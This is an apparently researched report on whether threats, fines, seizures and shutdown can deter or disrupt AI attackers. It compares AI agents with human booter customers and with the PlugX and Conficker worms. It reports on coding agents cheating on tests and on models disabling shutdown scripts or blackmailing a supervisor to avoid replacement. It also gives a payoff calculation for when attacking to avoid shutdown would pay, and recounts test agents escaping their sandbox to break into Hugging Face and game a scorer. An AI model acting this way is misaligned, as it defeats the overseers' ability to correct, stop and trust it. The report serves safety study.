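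The notice lowered the odds of cheating by about 40%, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.093). The effect also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of attempts without the notice and 75% with it, while the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen barely changed. Two Claude models never cheated, even without the notice. Of two models added later, Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the notice and 26 with it, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time in both conditions. These breakdowns by model are exploratory.

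A plain instruction prevented cheating better than the auditor did. When Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority over the tests and that they could report a conflict, none cheated in 280 attempts. Nearly all the agents that cheated on the original tasks had noticed the conflict, so they lacked a clear instruction about which rule to follow and an approved way to fail.

In the other experiment, from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), some prompts warned of a fine. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. With a $2,400 fine and an audit described as "unlikely", breaking the rule would still save money on average. Other prompts raised the fine to $7,200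 and called an audit "likely", which makes obeying cheaper if the chance of a fine exceeds one in three.

Becker's theory explains only part of the result. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded regulation when the fine was large, but only 34% of the time when it was small, as the theory predicts. However, it also always obeyed when the prompt mentioned no fine, where the theory predicts the least compliance. Several other models also complied less after learning of a small fine, as if it were a fee for permission, though some ignored it. Models sensitive to enforcement complied more after news that another company had been fined. With the small fine in place, this news raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. A tight deadline outweighed nearly every other factor, and no model facing one complied more than 9% of the time when the fine was small and the regulation neutrally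 worded. Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs.

In this experiment the company would pay the fine. The assistant had no money to lose, but its instructions told it to be careful with costs, so a fine for the company affected how well it did its job. Threats against an operator might therefore influence an agent that still cares about the operator's interests, but they would not influence an escaped copy that no longer serves anyone.

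### Who needs a future for these measures to work

Collier and colleagues think the search advertisements undermined a common belief that booting is harmless and practically legal. They doubt that the advertisements worked by changing how customers weighed the risks. British attacks stopped growing but did not collapse, which suggests that the campaign kept newcomers out more than it persuaded regular customers to quit.

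Readers of such a warning learn that the act is a crime and that they could be prosecuted for it. Some teenagers may stop because they hadn't known the law, while others who knew it may stop because a criminal record would ruin the career they hope for. The British data can't separate these two groups, and only the second group's reason depends on having a future to protect. An AI agent trained to respect rules might respond like the first group, as the coding agents did when someone told them which rule took priority. But a warning adds little if the agent already knows it is trespassing.

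*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so the threat of prosecution has less power to deter them. Lemieux and Abouzeid found no equivalent of deterrence by punishment in the incidents of 2026.

Seizures make attacking harder whether or not anyone is afraid, but much of their measured effect also came from people losing interest. Twenty-three of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 never returned, and a few of their operators advertised their source code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. Most customers did not follow the surviving sites to their new addresses. By May, the police were mostly facing operators who had already come back once, and they all came back again. An AI attacker would probably resemble this persistent group, since some of the agents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied kept working on a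 task for 10 to 34 hours.

The booter data include at least one automated customer. Months after the first seizures, a program using a single account was still sending orders for three-hour attacks, at times several hundred a day, to a site that the police had taken over. The police's warning page did not stop the program from sending orders, but the orders no longer reached a working booter.

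## PlugX and Conficker: malicious software that outlived its operators

The program that kept ordering attacks from a seized booter presumably had an owner who could have switched it off. PlugX and Conficker, which are *worms* (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer), kept running after their operators stopped giving orders. Threats could not affect either one, but defenders removed much of the danger by taking over the internet addresses where infected computers looked for instructions.

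### PlugX: a worm that reported to an empty address

PlugX lets an intruder control someone else's Windows computer and copy its files. Hackers working for the Chinese state have used it for more than a decade, and around 2020 they added a version that spreads by USB stick. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) explains how this version works without orders from its operators. An infected stick hides its owner's files in a folder and shows a shortcut instead. Clicking the shortcut opens the folder, so nothing seems wrong, but it also installs PlugX on the computer. The computer then infects other sticks plugged into it. PlugX also copies certain files onto them, which lets it carry documents out of computers that have no internet connection.

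For anything else, PlugX contacted a control server whose numeric address was written into its code. The server could send it commands to search the computer, upload files or delete them. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* reported outbreaks as far apart as Papua New Guinea and Ghana. Aimé and Meslay, of the French security company Sekoia, investigated the address these infections shared. In September 2023 they found no server running there and acquired the address for $7.

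Sekoia's server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Redirecting infected computers to a machine that researchers or police control is called *sinkholing*. Over six months, requests came from more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with about 90,000 to 100,000 making contact on any one day. The daily figure is a better guide to how many computers were infected, because many home connections change address over time and so are counted more than once in the six-month total. Neither figure is an exact count of computers, since a whole office may share one address. Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record.

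The hackers kept hacking after they abandoned the server. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, an FBI agent attributes this version of PlugX to Mustang Panda, a group that the FBI believes the Chinese government pays, and lists European shipping companies among the group's targets in 2024.

PlugX encrypted its messages, but part of the key was in the program and the rest came from whoever ran the server. It could not check whether the server still belonged to the worm's makers. Anyone with $7 could have bought the address and ordered the infected computers to install something worse. Aimé and Meslay therefore wanted to remove the worm as well as watch it, and they found two ways to remove it.

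PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, which the server could trigger by sending the same reply to every infected computer. The command would not clean infected USB sticks, so a stick could bring the worm back. The server could instead send a cleaning program that also treated the stick, but this would work only if the stick was plugged in at the time, and it would mean moving and deleting files on a stranger's property.

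### Removing software from other people's computers

Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks and 22 were interested in removal. Ten went ahead, supervised by the Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie, and mostly used the simpler self-delete command. They sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, nearly eleven per address. Repeats are likely where many computers share a connection or where infected USB sticks keep reinfecting them.

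The United States acted under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which allows one magistrate judge to authorise remote searches of computers outside the judge's district if hackers have damaged them and they are in five or more districts. The underlying offence is damage to protected computers, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A), and the law defines damage broadly enough to cover an unwanted infection. The FBI asked to "seize" PlugX as an instrument of that crime, which in practice meant deleting it. In 2021, the FBI had applied under the same rule for a warrant to search computers infected with the Emotet malware (Newman, 2021, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*).

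When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and its French partners asked for its internet address and, if the computer was in the United States, sent the self-delete command. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrant did not let agents read or copy the owner's documents. Owners learned of the operation only afterwards, through their internet providers, because the FBI feared that publicity would prompt the hackers to change the malware. Yet Aimé and Meslay had already described the server's address and the command at a public conference in April 2024, four months before the first warrant. In December, the FBI was still seeing "a consistent rate of disinfection", so if the hackers knew about the plan, they had not stopped it.

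The Justice Department announced the operation in January 2025. Under nine successive warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. That figure counts addresses rather than computers, but in December 2024 the FBI still believed that many computers were infected. The command could only reach computers that went online and contacted the server.

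### Conficker: new addresses every day

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier. Many owners had not installed the patch, and most estimates put the number of infected computers above five million. These computers formed a *botnet*, a network of infected computers under common control.

PlugX relied on an address that someone else could block or buy. Conficker's author (possibly more than one person) avoided this weakness by having each infected computer generate a new list of 250 domain names every day and check them for instructions. The author could generate the same list, register any one of the names and put new instructions there, so blocking a name from the previous day's list didn't prevent this.

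But the formula for the names was inside the worm. Researchers extracted it, worked out the names for future days and began registering them first. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that one company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense, which it could not keep up alone. In February 2009, Microsoft, security researchers, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, formed what became the Conficker Working Group. The registries blocked names from being registered, and some of the names researchers had already registered led to sinkholes where they could count infections.

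The method works only as long as someone keeps doing it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes an earlier attempt against Srizbi, a spam botnet. The security company FireEye registered the domain names Srizbi was going to use, which kept its operators out for about two weeks. FireEye could not afford to keep registering names indefinitely, and the operators regained control.

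Conficker's author was also still updating the worm. When researchers cut off a file that it used to look up computers' locations, the next version carried its own copy. Microsoft announced the joint effort on 12 February 2009, and by 16 February researchers had identified a version that could receive updates without contacting a particular domain. Conficker C appeared later that month. It generated 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .cn) and let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. Defenders now needed help from registries around the world, some of which would not block a name without a court order.

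Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day. If it chose them at random, about 1% of the computers would contact any one name the defenders missed that day. If the defenders missed one name every day for a month, about 26% would contact at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). Computers that got the update could then pass it to others, so even a few missed names could let it spread widely.

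Nearly a million computers moved to version C despite the blocking. In April 2009, the author used it to install a spam program and fake antivirus software, apparently for a criminal group. Still, almost everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the Working Group had kept the author from regaining control of the whole botnet, though they were judging their own work. Fear may also have contributed to the result. Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction, and some analysts suspected that the attention had scared the author away from a more damaging attack. The first version of Conficker, but not the next, had also checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, perhaps because the author lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law.

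Conficker accepted only updates signed with a secret key that presumably only its author held. The Working Group could therefore occupy the addresses but, unlike Sekoia and the police in the later PlugX case, could not send a removal command. Someone had to clean each computer separately. In October 2009, about seven million systems were still infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports nearly a million infected machines six years after the sinkholing began, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet by then.

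Asghari and colleagues found that some machines infected with Conficker also had GameOver Zeus, another piece of malware, so a computer that nobody cleans may attract other attackers. Some internet providers may have thought a botnet without a controller was not worth cleaning up. Old infections also persist in industry. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes companies that installed network monitoring in industrial systems for the first time in years and found common malware on old Windows machines.

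### Disruption without fear

Cutting the control channel stopped the functions that depended on it in both worms, even though neither worm could feel fear. PlugX's makers could no longer use the old server to retrieve files from infected computers, but the worm kept infecting USB sticks and copying files onto them. Aimé and Meslay called its way of spreading "nearly unstoppable".

Worms have no goals, so they are a poor model for predicting how an AI attacker would behave. They are useful here for isolating what disruption achieves when there is no motive to influence. The police operations against LockBit and the booters closed servers and frightened people at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Nobody could frighten an abandoned worm, so sinkholing could affect it only by removing something it needed. Conficker fits this description only after its author left, and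 PlugX is the clearer case. Neither shows that the same measures would work against an attacker that looks for a way around them.

The measures worked partly because the abandoned code could not change in response. PlugX kept contacting the same address for years, and its self-delete command worked the same way on every infected computer. Researchers could take the code apart and test the command before anyone used it. Conficker generated a new list of addresses every day, but its formula for doing so stayed the same until its author released a new version. While the author was active, a new version could make a defence inadequate within weeks.

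An AI attacker could adapt on its own. If it lost an address, it might find another or arrange a new place to exchange messages with its other copies. The agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, for example, rebuilt a message board they used for coordination. An AI that stopped trusting its usual server could also ignore a command from it that PlugX would have carried out.

A misaligned AI would not have a self-delete command unless someone had built one in. Rohlf, who treats worms as a precedent for self-replicating AI, suggests designing models so that other computers can identify them or limit their abilities. He concedes that criminals could remove such features or never include them. A command that anyone can send, like PlugX's, is also dangerous because a hostile stranger could use it as easily as the police. Requiring a signature, as Conficker did, would prevent this if a trustworthy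 party held the key.

An AI attacker might still share some of the worms' weaknesses. Its weights stay the same unless someone retrains it, so a developer with a copy could test how the model reacts when it loses a server or receives a false message. These tests would predict its behaviour less reliably than researchers predicted Conficker's domains, because a model's behaviour depends on what it has read and done so far, and may vary even when those are the same. Its copies would need a channel to coordinate, which defenders could watch or block. A large model would also need specialised hardware, whereas a worm can run unnoticed on an old office computer.

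## Shutdown as a threat: experiments on current models and the arithmetic of deterrence

PlugX and Conficker had no goals, so nobody could threaten them. An AI agent usually has at least the task someone gave it, which it cannot finish if it is switched off. Shutdown is therefore the obvious candidate for an AI equivalent of prison. Switching off an instance certainly incapacitates it, but it is less clear that the prospect of shutdown would deter an AI attacker. Experiments show that some models act to avoid shutdown, but not that the threat of it makes them behave better.

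### Models that disabled their own off switch

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems could escape human control, first reported its shutdown experiment in 2025. The researchers asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a small program whenever they needed the next one. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. The model could make the request anyway or first interfere with the script, for example by renaming it. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems.

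*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of attempts. Thorstad, a philosopher, finds this unsurprising because the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that they should comply even if this interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the message said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports about 90% for Grok 4 despite a strong instruction, perhaps from a different version of the prompt.

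A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. In its version of the experiment, the team told the models that shutdown took priority and that they could comply by requesting the next problem as usual. Thorstad reports that all three models tested then complied every time. They still complied when the team told them that it would wipe them and install a more capable system. In another version, the models complied every time even without the clearer instructions when the shutdown message arrived only after they had handed in their answers.

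### Blackmail to prevent a replacement

Unlike the maths experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, gave models a chance to hurt someone. A Claude model with access to a fictional company's emails could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Other companies' models did the same, and Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

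These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone at work. The researchers wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune, that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. Getting the models to blackmail also took some effort. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of the researchers, who describes adding details until harm looked like the only choice: nobody could reach the chief executive, colleagues had already failed to change the decision, and the deadline was close.

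The researchers also asked Claude whether it thought the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. Nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap. If the belief did matter, tests like this one understate how often Claude would resort to blackmail in a real company.

A model that suspects a test has reason to think that someone is watching, but it also has less to gain from blackmail, because a test has no real supervisor to give in and no real shutdown to prevent. Even an AI with no fear of detection would have less reason to make the threat, so the gap might not reflect deterrence.

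Trying to change the belief directly had no clear effect on blackmail. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a blackmail test on a Qwen model that researchers had trained to accept facts stated in a marked part of the prompt. The model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without any added fact. When the prompt included a statement that the deployment was real, the model blackmailed in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where the statement appeared. But this model had rarely called the scenario a test in the first place (5 of 120 runs), so there was little suspicion to remove, and the result does not contradict the one for Claude.

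### How newer models respond when asked to stop

Most of these models are more than a year old. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones in a less dramatic way. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, inserted at some point a request to stop, and looked at what the model did next. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The recordings came from two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They ran 63,000 tests in all.

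On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any of the three. Some agents checked the signature, found that the request was genuine and carried on anyway. These cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat.

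Agents complied much less often without the signature check. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5%, Kimi K3's from 3.9% to 29.1%, and Fable 5's from 0% to 23%. In most of the failures without the check, on both benchmarks, the agent kept working and never refused or asked for a delay.

Part of this is reasonable caution, because an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read and were supposed to ignore. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A company under attack could in principle plant such requests on its own computers to stop AI intruders, much as some honeypots already contain misleading text, but this would work only on the more obedient models.

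These results are better evidence about ordinary shutdowns than about attackers. The agents had permitted tasks, and the tests measured only how they responded to a shutdown request, not whether they would try to prevent one. An agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would therefore have scored perfectly. The agents' goals also came only from the prompt, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a model that acquired a misaligned goal in training might resist more.

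### Finishing the task or avoiding the end

A model might resist shutdown because it has a task to finish, or because it has come to treat being switched off as bad in itself. In the first case, self-preservation is a means to finishing the task and should disappear once the task is complete or no longer matters, whereas in the second it should remain. So if an agent resists only for the sake of its current task, a threat to switch it off next month gives it no reason to behave today.

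The maths experiments fit the first explanation better. Resistance disappeared when the task was already complete, and clear instructions about priority removed most or all of it. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks rather than a general wish to survive. In the study by Biyani and colleagues, the message that someone had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures on all three sets of recordings. But that message did not mention shutting the model down, so it may simply have been easier to accept.

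The reasons that agents give are harder to use. In 12 to 26% of the failures that Biyani and colleagues analysed, the agent said that the task came first, and in others it said that the task was nearly finished. Kimi was warned that it had almost used up its text budget and told to stop, but wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix". In about half the failures on SWE-bench, however, the agent gave no reason. Stated reasons can also mislead. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. When someone proposes to replace them, they argue that users would lose accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. A model that cared only about the work could make the same argument.

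Other evidence is similarly ambiguous. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Palisade saw more resistance to shutdown when it told models they would never run again. This could reflect an aversion to ending, or concern for the task, since a model that never runs again cannot finish it.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' recommendations show self-preservation. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented cases in which a company could replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same figures twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. Most of the models reversed their recommendation to favour the system they were playing in over 40% of the cases. Grok 4 Fast did this in 78% of cases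 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. When models reversed, they warned about the cost and risk of switching while playing the system in use, but dismissed those costs while playing the replacement.

This bias may be closer to taking sides than to fearing shutdown, because the models argued just as readily for a proposed replacement that was not yet installed and so had no position to lose. The bias also shrank when models reasoned for longer before answering, falling from 86% to 42% for one small Qwen model.

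The two motives may not stay separate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that a common method of inferring people's values from their choices can mistake a means for an end. Someone who eats vegetables only for their health may look like someone who loves vegetables. The proof does not concern shutdown, but training could plausibly lead an AI to value staying switched on, which is useful for almost any task, as an end in itself.

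In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious weaknesses. They did not have high confidence that the results of any of the studies would carry over to real use. The newer experiments fill some of these gaps but do not settle why models resist shutdown. They show that unfinished work is enough to produce resistance, but they do not rule out a weaker aversion to being shut down that clear instructions can override.

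### What a shutdown takes away

An operator might stop one instance of an AI, stop every instance, or delete the weights so that nobody can start another. How much the AI loses in each case depends on what it is trying to achieve.

Suppose an agent is stealing files for its own purposes, and a defender stops it halfway. If no other copy knows about the theft, the agent has failed. If it has left notes where another copy can find them, that copy can continue, with little lost except time. An agent that cared only about the goal would then lose little by being shut down, while one that cared about its own continued running would lose more, even if another copy could still achieve the goal. Deleting all the weights would threaten both kinds of agent, but a developer cannot be sure of deleting every copy once someone has stolen or leaked one. Even if every copy were deleted, a different model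 with the same goal might finish the work. Retraining could be worse than deletion for an agent devoted to its goal, because a retrained copy might work against that goal.

The experiments offer only hints about which of these losses current models respond to. Migliarini and colleagues found less bias when they described the successor as a continuation of the model. But in a test of Claude Opus 4, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs even when its replacement supposedly shared its values, according to the technology site Glitchwire. The prompt told Claude to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, so the test is poor evidence of what Claude would do without that instruction. A model may also act on behalf of something other than itself. In a follow-up with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic lists protecting another model among the ways a model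 might act against a user's instructions.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, citing models' attempts to avoid shutdown as one of its reasons. The promise should make retirement less threatening to a model that minds permanent deletion, because someone could run the model again. It would not help a model that minds being interrupted, because a stored model cannot finish its task. The promise may remove a reason to resist retirement, but it adds no reason to obey, because it would also cover a model that attacked someone.

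### When a threat provokes and when it deters

The calculation below quantifies the difference between a conditional and an unconditional threat. It simplifies the model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* and includes the possibility that the AI's attempt to seize control fails.

Suppose that the AI receives a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and that it discounts the future slightly, so that each step counts for 99% as much as the one before. If nobody ever switches it off, the total is

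1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

Now suppose that there is a 1% chance of shutdown at every step, whatever the AI does. Its chance of still running also falls by 1% a step, so obedience is worth

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

Suppose also that the AI loses nothing by trying an attack unless it fails. If the attack succeeds, the AI is safe from shutdown and can expect 100. If it fails, the operator switches the AI off at once and it gets nothing. If *s* is the chance of success, the attack is worth 100*s*, which is more than 50 when *s* is above one half. The AI would gain only its own safety, so the threat of shutdown is its only reason to attack.

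If the operator switches the AI off only after a failed attack, obedience is worth 100. The attack is still worth 100*s*, which is never more than 100, so the AI has no reason to try it. But a successful attack might gain the AI more than its own safety, such as far more computing power. If success is worth 1,000, attacking is worth more than obeying when *s* is above 10%.

| When the AI faces shutdown | Value of obeying | Attack pays if success is worth 100 | Attack pays if success is worth 1,000 |
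|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance at every step, whatever it does | about 50 | above about a 50% chance of success | above about 5% |
| Only after a failed attack | 100 | never | above 10% |

An unconditional threat can therefore provoke an attack that would otherwise not be worth attempting, while a conditional threat can deter one. In Becker's terms, the conditional threat works partly by making the lawful alternative more valuable. Denial works in every case in the table, because none of these attacks is worth attempting if better security cuts the chance of success from 20% to 4%.

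More frequent shutdowns give the AI more reason to attack. At a 10% chance of shutdown per step, obedience is worth only about 9 steps' worth of reward, so the AI would attack to protect itself if its chance of success were above about 9%. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* describes how this could escalate. People who know that the AI would gain by attacking have a reason to shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has more reason to attack. The original model assumes that an attack always succeeds but may lose the AI some reward. With the same 1% risk and 99% discount factor, an AI in that model would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk.

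The results also depend on how far ahead the AI looks. If each step counted for only 90% as much as the one before, freedom from shutdown would be worth 10 and obedience under the 1% risk would be worth about 9.2. The AI would then need a 92% chance of success before attacking for its own safety.

The conditional threat is weaker when the operator catches fewer failed attacks. Suppose the operator notices only half of them, and an AI whose failure goes unnoticed carries on as before. The attack with the larger prize is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above 5%, compared with 10% when the operator catches every failure.

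If copies of an AI will keep pursuing its goals, it has less reason to resist shutdown, but the threat of shutdown also deters it less. Suppose that other copies would still achieve 90% of what a stopped instance would have achieved. The unconditional threat then becomes much less provocative. Obedience is worth about 95, so even a certain escape would gain the AI only 5, and a small downside to attacking would be enough to deter it. The conditional threat also becomes weaker, because a failed attack still leaves the AI with 90. It would then try for the prize of 1,000 even with only about a 1% chance of success.

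The best-known experiments all used unconditional threats. In the blackmail test, the supervisor had already decided on the shutdown, so obedience would not have saved Claude. In the maths test, the next request triggered the shutdown regardless of how the model had behaved. These experiments can show that a threat of shutdown provokes some models, but not whether a promise to leave a well-behaved model running would deter it from attacking. To test this, researchers would have to offer models something to gain from an attack and tell some of them, but not others, that they would be shut down only if they tried it.

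Even that experiment might not confirm the deterrence calculation, in which an instruction matters only if it changes a reward or a probability. In the maths experiment, GPT-5 routinely resisted shutdown but stopped entirely when given a clearer instruction, although the shutdown itself stayed the same. Current models seem to respond to the operator's instructions at least as much as to what they stand to lose.

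### The case against expecting strong resistance

Thorstad doubts that the existing evidence supports strong claims about AI systems resisting shutdown. He accepts that some models resist in some situations and that later ones probably will too, but he questions whether they would resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe. Palisade's task involved no serious harm, and he warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. When models were clearly instructed to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and the other models' results look more like evidence against widespread resistance.

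He also disputes the theoretical argument that almost any capable agent will avoid shutdown because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. An agent with several goals may also care about people or their wishes, which can outweigh its wish to continue. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when that means giving up something else they value. Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. An agent that cares about consequences should take an urgent request as a sign that carrying on may do harm, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a reason to obey whatever the consequences.

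This reply works best for an AI whose values are mostly good. A misaligned AI may care about neither the harm nor the request, in which case the information in the request gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad answers that an AI that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is a fair point about most failures of today's models, but it applies less to an AI attacker, which by definition has already chosen to do something its developers would reject. In Anthropic's test, according to the account quoted by thezvi, the models understood that blackmail was wrong and chose it anyway.

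*ShutdownMod*, which came out after Thorstad's paper, partly supports him. Most of the models tested rarely resisted shutdown, and giving them a way to confirm the request usually reduced resistance. But a clear, verified request did not always prevent it, though again on tasks where nobody would have come to harm.

If Thorstad is right, people have less reason to fear that AI systems will resist shutdown, but the threat of shutdown is also less likely to deter those systems. A model that calmly accepts shutdown when an operator asks has not shown that it would give up anything to avoid being shut down.

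### Agents built not to mind

Some researchers want to train this indifference into agents deliberately. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, aim to train agents that have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time, but still do as well as they can in whatever time they have. In a game described by Thorstad, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button so that it is shut down after five moves instead of two. An ordinary agent presses the button if the extra moves let it reach more coins. An agent trained this way presses it about half the time, and collects as many coins as it can whether or not it does.

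Thorstad objects that this makes the agent less useful, because more time often lets an agent do more good. In the game, the trained agent would still choose the shorter route about half the time, no matter how many coins were within reach of the longer one. He thinks this loss of usefulness may not be justified if the resistance that the training prevents turns out to be rare or easy to fix with clear instructions. Cullen and colleagues know about this drawback and accept it because they want agents that people can switch off.

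In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. A dangerous system would then try to switch itself off instead of escaping. But shutdown would no longer work as a punishment, because it would be the system's goal. If operators switched such a system off only when it misbehaved, they would give it a reason to misbehave.

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown poses the milder problem that threatening to shut it down has no effect, but it also gives the operator less trouble when someone does shut it down. This tradeoff is probably good while the developer still controls the AI, since the developer can stop it without threatening it. It is worse for an escaped copy, which people may be unable to shut down.

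## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. They were running on OpenAI's own computers and were still trying to pass the test. Unlike an escaped copy, they needed no money or hosting of their own. OpenAI could switch them off once it knew what they were doing, but it didn't find out until nine days after the break-in began.

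OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises its own investigation, and a longer technical report gives the details. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the scope of that inquiry and could remove confidential material. METR also had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that they often uncritically adopted the attacking agents' viewpoint. METR's account of the attackers' motives may therefore be too favourable.

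### The test and the message board

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent receives a description of a weakness in a program and must use it to retrieve a piece of data called a *flag*. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software from a shared server. During training in May, agents had discovered that they could leave one another messages on this server. In the first message, an agent asked for a missing file. By the end of the month, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

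Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the named weakness. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was hopeless because the program discarded everything the faulty component produced. It asked for ideas on the board, and other agents answered.

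Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online and shared them. From 11 July, the agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to gain more access. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories and some private test data.

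### What the agents wanted

Investigators could read the agents' *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Traces can misrepresent why a model acts, so "wanted" and "believed" here describe what the agents wrote.

Hugging Face thought that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says that looking up solutions was a primary reason for the agents' behavior, but adds that most of them already had the correct flag.

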